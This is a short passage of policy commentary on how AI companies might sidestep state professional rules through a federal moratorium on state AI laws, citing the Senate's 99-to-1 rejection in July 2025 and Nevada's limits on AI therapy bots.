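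AI companies can also escape professional rules by changing who makes the law. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025, would probably have blocked Nevada's limits on AI therapy without anyone having to show that the therapy bots were safe. It would probably also have blocked state rules for the most powerful models.
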